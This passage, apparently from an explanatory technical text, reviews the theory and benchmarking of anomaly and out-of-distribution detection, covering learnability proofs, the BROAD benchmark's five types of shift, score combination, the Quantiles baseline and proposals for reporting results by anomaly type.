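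Zhang and colleagues also consider anomalies that never coincide with normal inputs. A perfect density model would give every such anomaly a density of zero and so separate the two completely, but a nearly perfect model can still fail. Suppose there are a million equally common normal images and 100 possible anomalies, and a model wrongly spreads 0.01% of the total probability evenly over the anomalies. Each anomaly then has a probability of one in a million, and each normal image has slightly less. The model ranks every anomaly as more normal than every normal image, even though only one in 10,000 of the images it generates would be an anomaly. A close fit to normal data is therefore little evidence that a model will detect anomalies.

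### What has to be true of the anomalies

Computer scientists call a task learnable if some training method is certain to approach the best possible result as its training data grow. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, apply this idea to a method that trains only on normal data. Leaving aside the classifier's own mistakes, they measure

error = (1 − α) · share of normal inputs flagged + α · share of anomalies missed,

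where α is the share of inputs that are anomalies. The method has to approach the lowest possible error in every case under consideration, whatever the value of α.

A detector cannot perfectly separate normal inputs from anomalies if the two overlap. Suppose half of the ordinary butterflies in a collection are plain and half are spotted, while half of the hybrids are spotted and half are striped. A detector should accept the plain butterflies and flag the striped ones, but it also needs a rule for the spotted ones, which could be ordinary or hybrid.

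| Rule for spotted butterflies | Ordinary butterflies flagged | Hybrids missed | Error if 10% are hybrids | Error if 90% are hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Flag | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

The better rule depends on how common hybrids are, and photographs of ordinary butterflies contain no information about that, however many there are.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so it avoids this problem. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by comparing different kinds of anomaly. For example, suppose a factory makes equal numbers of red and blue mugs, and one invisible fault affects only red mugs while another affects only blue ones. A detector that rates red mugs as more anomalous has an AUROC of 0.75 on the red fault and 0.25 on the blue one. The scores are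 reversed for a detector that rates blue mugs as more anomalous. Training on good mugs gives no reason to prefer either detector.

A detector can be impossible to learn even when normal and anomalous inputs don't overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give an example where normal inputs can be any number from 0 to 1 except one, and the anomaly is always that missing number. A perfect detector exists, but no finite sample of normal numbers is enough to identify the missing one. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if 10% of inputs are anomalies, no training method can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every case without overlap, while accepting every input as normal gives an error of 10%.

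Fang and colleagues found that standard neural networks can learn to detect anomalies that never overlap with normal data if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. But without further assumptions, any image missing from the training data could be either normal or an anomaly, so a method might need to see nearly every normal image, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

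Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which further assumptions help. In the table, "convex" means the normal inputs fill a region without holes or dents.

| Assumption | Can a detector learn from enough normal data? | Can developers know in advance how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies never coincide with normal inputs | Not always | Not always |
| Every anomaly is more than a known distance from every normal input | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
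| No overlap, and the density of either normal inputs or anomalies changes smoothly | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not always | Not always |
| No overlap, the normal region is convex, and normal inputs are not concentrated on its edge | Yes | Not always |

The problem is easy if there is a minimum distance between anomalies and normal inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, every anomaly is more than 1 away from every normal input, and the training data are 2, 2.5 and 4. The detector can accept everything within 1 of a training example, which is every number from 1 to 5. It will then never accept an anomaly, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training data cover more of the normal region.

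A nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of 1 flags every input more than 1 away from all of its training examples, including kinds of input it was never tested on. However, a new anomaly may not be that far away. If the detector measures distance between a network's features, the anomaly may even lie among the training examples, as when Li and colleagues' network placed dogs among cats.

A smoothness assumption helps with near anomalies, because if the density of anomalies can't rise abruptly, few of them can lie just outside the normal region. The assumption may be reasonable for natural variation, but an attacker who keeps submitting the same image breaks it by putting all the anomalies at a single point.

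Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all situations. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may still do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have helpful properties. If so, a good benchmark score partly reflects the properties of the anomalies in that benchmark, and should change when those properties do.

### BROAD and its five kinds of shift

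OD-test, described earlier, measured how well detectors carried over to outliers from another dataset. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD to test a wider range of changes. It has twelve datasets and treats ImageNet photographs as normal. The anomalies fall into five types:

- objects from new classes
- photographs altered slightly to fool a classifier (adversarial attacks)
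- pictures of known classes made by image generators
- photographs damaged by heavy blur, noise, snow or brightness
- photographs that prominently show two or more known classes, such as a banana next to a laptop.

The researchers tested 17 existing scores on two networks, without training or tuning them on the anomalies. The table gives AUROC on the stronger network, a vision transformer, for five of these scores and the researchers' own combination. ViM combines features and logits.

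| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Damaged | Several classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Energy | 0.955 | 0.597 | 0.659 | 0.838 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
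| Combination of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

All five existing scores did well on new classes, the type of anomaly that most earlier papers had used. ViM did almost as well as the best detector on new classes but not much better than guessing on attacks, a weakness that testing only on new classes would have hidden. Using Mahalanobis distance from every layer gave the best results on attacks and damaged photographs but failed badly on pictures with several classes, which it usually rated as more normal than ordinary photographs.

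The source of the pictures could have caused that failure, since the ones with several classes came from a different collection. To check, Guille-Escuret and colleagues made a matching set from that collection with only one known class in each picture. The all-layer Mahalanobis score on this set was 0.467, close to guessing, so most of the effect came from the additional objects.

The averages for each type also hide large differences. On the other network, a ResNet-50, energy had an average AUROC of 0.596 across four sets of attacks. It scored 0.845 on one set and 0.185 on another, though both were attacks on that same network. The second attack probably made the network very confident in its wrong answers, and high confidence makes an input look normal by its energy score. The average of about 0.6 is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would do on a new attack.

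An operator may not want an alarm for all five types. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled 89% of the pictures from one image generator, compared with 74% of real photographs. An alarm on those pictures would help find fakes but would rarely prevent a wrong label.

### How much combining scores helps

Since different scores miss different anomalies, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several of them.

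1. Choose eight scores that are not too closely related on normal data.
2. Compute all eight for a set of held-out normal photographs that the network labels correctly.
3. Fit a density model to these lists of eight numbers, using a mixture of ten Gaussians.
4. Give a new photograph a high anomaly score if its own list of eight numbers has a low density.

This can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two of the scores are nearly always both near 2 or both near 8 on normal photographs. A photograph that scores 2 on one and 8 on the other is suspicious, though each score is common by itself.

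On the vision transformer, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. It did slightly better than any single score on generated pictures and pictures with several classes, and slightly worse than the best one on the other three types. On the ResNet-50, the best combination averaged 0.739, about two percentage points above SHE, an existing score that averaged 0.719. The paper describes the gain as about four points, but that is the lead over ReAct, a weaker existing score.

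The combination for the vision transformer took more than 11 times as long as running the network alone. A faster version with five scores added only 25% to the running time and averaged 0.827, so it is the better choice for many uses.

These results support using several different scores when the type of anomaly is unknown. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen anomalies. The researchers didn't tune the combination on the test anomalies, but they designed it knowing which five types they would test. Zhang and colleagues' proof also applies to the combination, because it still gives each input a single number.

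An attacker can deliberately look for a detector's blind spots. Carlini and Wagner, cited by Guille-Escuret and colleagues, defeated detectors of altered images by designing attacks to fool both the detector and the classifier. A good average score on attacks designed without the detector in mind gives no assurance against such an attacker.

### A simple rule that ranked second

Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that averaging over unlike anomalies can make a benchmark misleading. They demonstrate this with a rule called Quantiles, which takes only a few lines of code:

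anomaly score = share of an input's features that are below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data.

If three of the ten measurements in a patient's record are this extreme, its score is 0.3. The rule checks each measurement separately and does not account for how they relate to one another.

The researchers compared Quantiles with four established or recent detectors on *ADBench* (2022), a large collection of mostly tabular datasets. They ranked the five methods by AUROC on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Quantiles came second, behind a diffusion-based method and just ahead of two other neural-network methods, but it did not differ statistically significantly from any of the other four.

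Yet Quantiles fails on a simple case. Suppose the normal points are spread evenly round a ring of radius 10, and the anomaly is at the centre. Both of the anomaly's coordinates are 0, in the middle of their usual range, so it gets the lowest score. About 20% of the normal points have one coordinate beyond the percentile limits, so they score higher than the anomaly. The other 80% tie with it, so the AUROC is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, worse than guessing. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag the anomaly because it is 10 away from every training point.

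The five methods may still differ in quality, because a difference can be real but too small or too variable to reach statistical significance, and ranks don't record how far apart the scores were. Extreme values may also be a good sign of an anomaly in many of these datasets, in which case Quantiles deserved its rank. But the ring shows that a method with a good average rank can still have a serious weakness.

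Other results from the same benchmark support the argument. Röchner and colleagues report that *ADBench* compared 14 detectors that need no labels on 57 datasets and found no overall winner. *ADBench* then tested artificial anomalies of known types, and different detectors clearly did best on different types. A nearest-neighbour detector did best on global anomalies, which are far from the normal data as a whole. Local Outlier Factor, which compares an input's density with that of its neighbours, did best on local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with nearby points.

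BROAD shows how much a detector's average score depends on the mix of anomalies. On the vision transformer, last-layer Mahalanobis distance averages 0.776 across the five types, weighted equally, and the all-layer version averages 0.738. Without the pictures that contain several classes, the all-layer version would lead by 0.857 to 0.811.

### Declared scenarios and hidden types

Röchner and colleagues want researchers to compare detectors within declared scenarios. A scenario groups applications that have the same requirements for a detector, even if they come from different fields. Its description includes the type of data, the type of anomaly, how rare anomalies are, whether labels are available, and whether detection must happen in real time. For instance, monitoring patients in intensive care might require real-time processing and a low miss rate. The table summarises their three examples.

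| Scenario | Possible uses | What a good detector should do |
|---|---|---|
| Localised faults in images | Inspecting parts and materials | Mark the faulty pixels accurately |
| Varied and unknown anomalies | Checking medical databases, searching astronomical data | Find many different causes instead of repeated cases of one |
| Anomalies that someone is hiding | Fraud, network intrusion | Raise few false alarms, because each investigation is expensive |

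One objection to scoring detectors by scenario is that it would split the field into many small benchmarks, and developers could look for one in which their own method wins. Röchner and colleagues reply that the needs of the application, not the algorithm, should determine how a scenario is scored. They would create a scenario only if it covered enough applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors performed indistinguishably. Researchers could still report common measures alongside the scenario-specific ones.

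Their proposal seems to conflict with blind evaluation, because a test that declares the type of anomaly gives evidence only about known unknowns.

Many practitioners need results for a declared type of anomaly. A factory that has had trouble with scratches for years wants to know which method finds scratches, and an average over scratches, network attacks and tumours would be a poor guide. A hidden mixture of anomalies suits a laboratory that wants to notice a pathogen unlike any on record, because declaring the type would give the laboratory's developers information they wouldn't have in real use.

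The scenario of varied and unknown anomalies doesn't require anyone to name the types in advance, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. An organiser could keep the types of anomaly secret but declare the kind of data, the false-alarm limit and the time available for each answer, which developers need to build a usable system. Rewarding detectors for finding a variety of anomalies, as Röchner and colleagues suggest, would also improve a blind test. If 90 of 100 hidden anomalies are scratches and the other ten are all of different types, a detector that finds all the scratches and nothing else catches 90% of the anomalies but only one of the 11 types.

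### Reporting by type after a blind test

The natural compromise is to hide the anomaly types during the test and publish a separate result for each afterwards, so that practitioners can look up the type closest to their own problem. With separate results, nobody has to agree on how much each type should count towards an average. The organisers can also report each method's worst result, which in BROAD's table is 0.733 for the combination and 0.261 for all-layer Mahalanobis distance.

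Splitting the results by anomaly type leaves less data for each. If a test has ten anomalies of each of ten types and a detector catches five of one type, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate on that type runs from about 19% to 81%. With many detectors and many types, some detectors will seem especially good at one type by chance. Organisers therefore need to collect enough anomalies of each type before the test, and should check any surprising result on new examples.

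The organisers also have to decide what counts as one type of anomaly. BROAD's "attacks" included one that the energy score detected well and one on which it did much worse than guessing. Publishing the result for every dataset or generating method, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues did, lets readers notice such differences.

Even a perfect result leaves considerable uncertainty about other types. If a detector fails on a share m of all types, the chance that n randomly chosen types include none of its failures is

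(1 − m)ⁿ.

With five types, this chance stays above 5% until m reaches about 45%, so a detector that passed on all five could easily be failing on a third of the types it might encounter. With 30 types, the chance falls to 5% when m is about 10%.

Those limits assume that the organisers chose the anomaly types at random from all those that might occur. No organiser can do that, so the true share of failures among unforeseen types could be higher. A failure is easier to interpret, because a single missed type proves that the detector has a blind spot.
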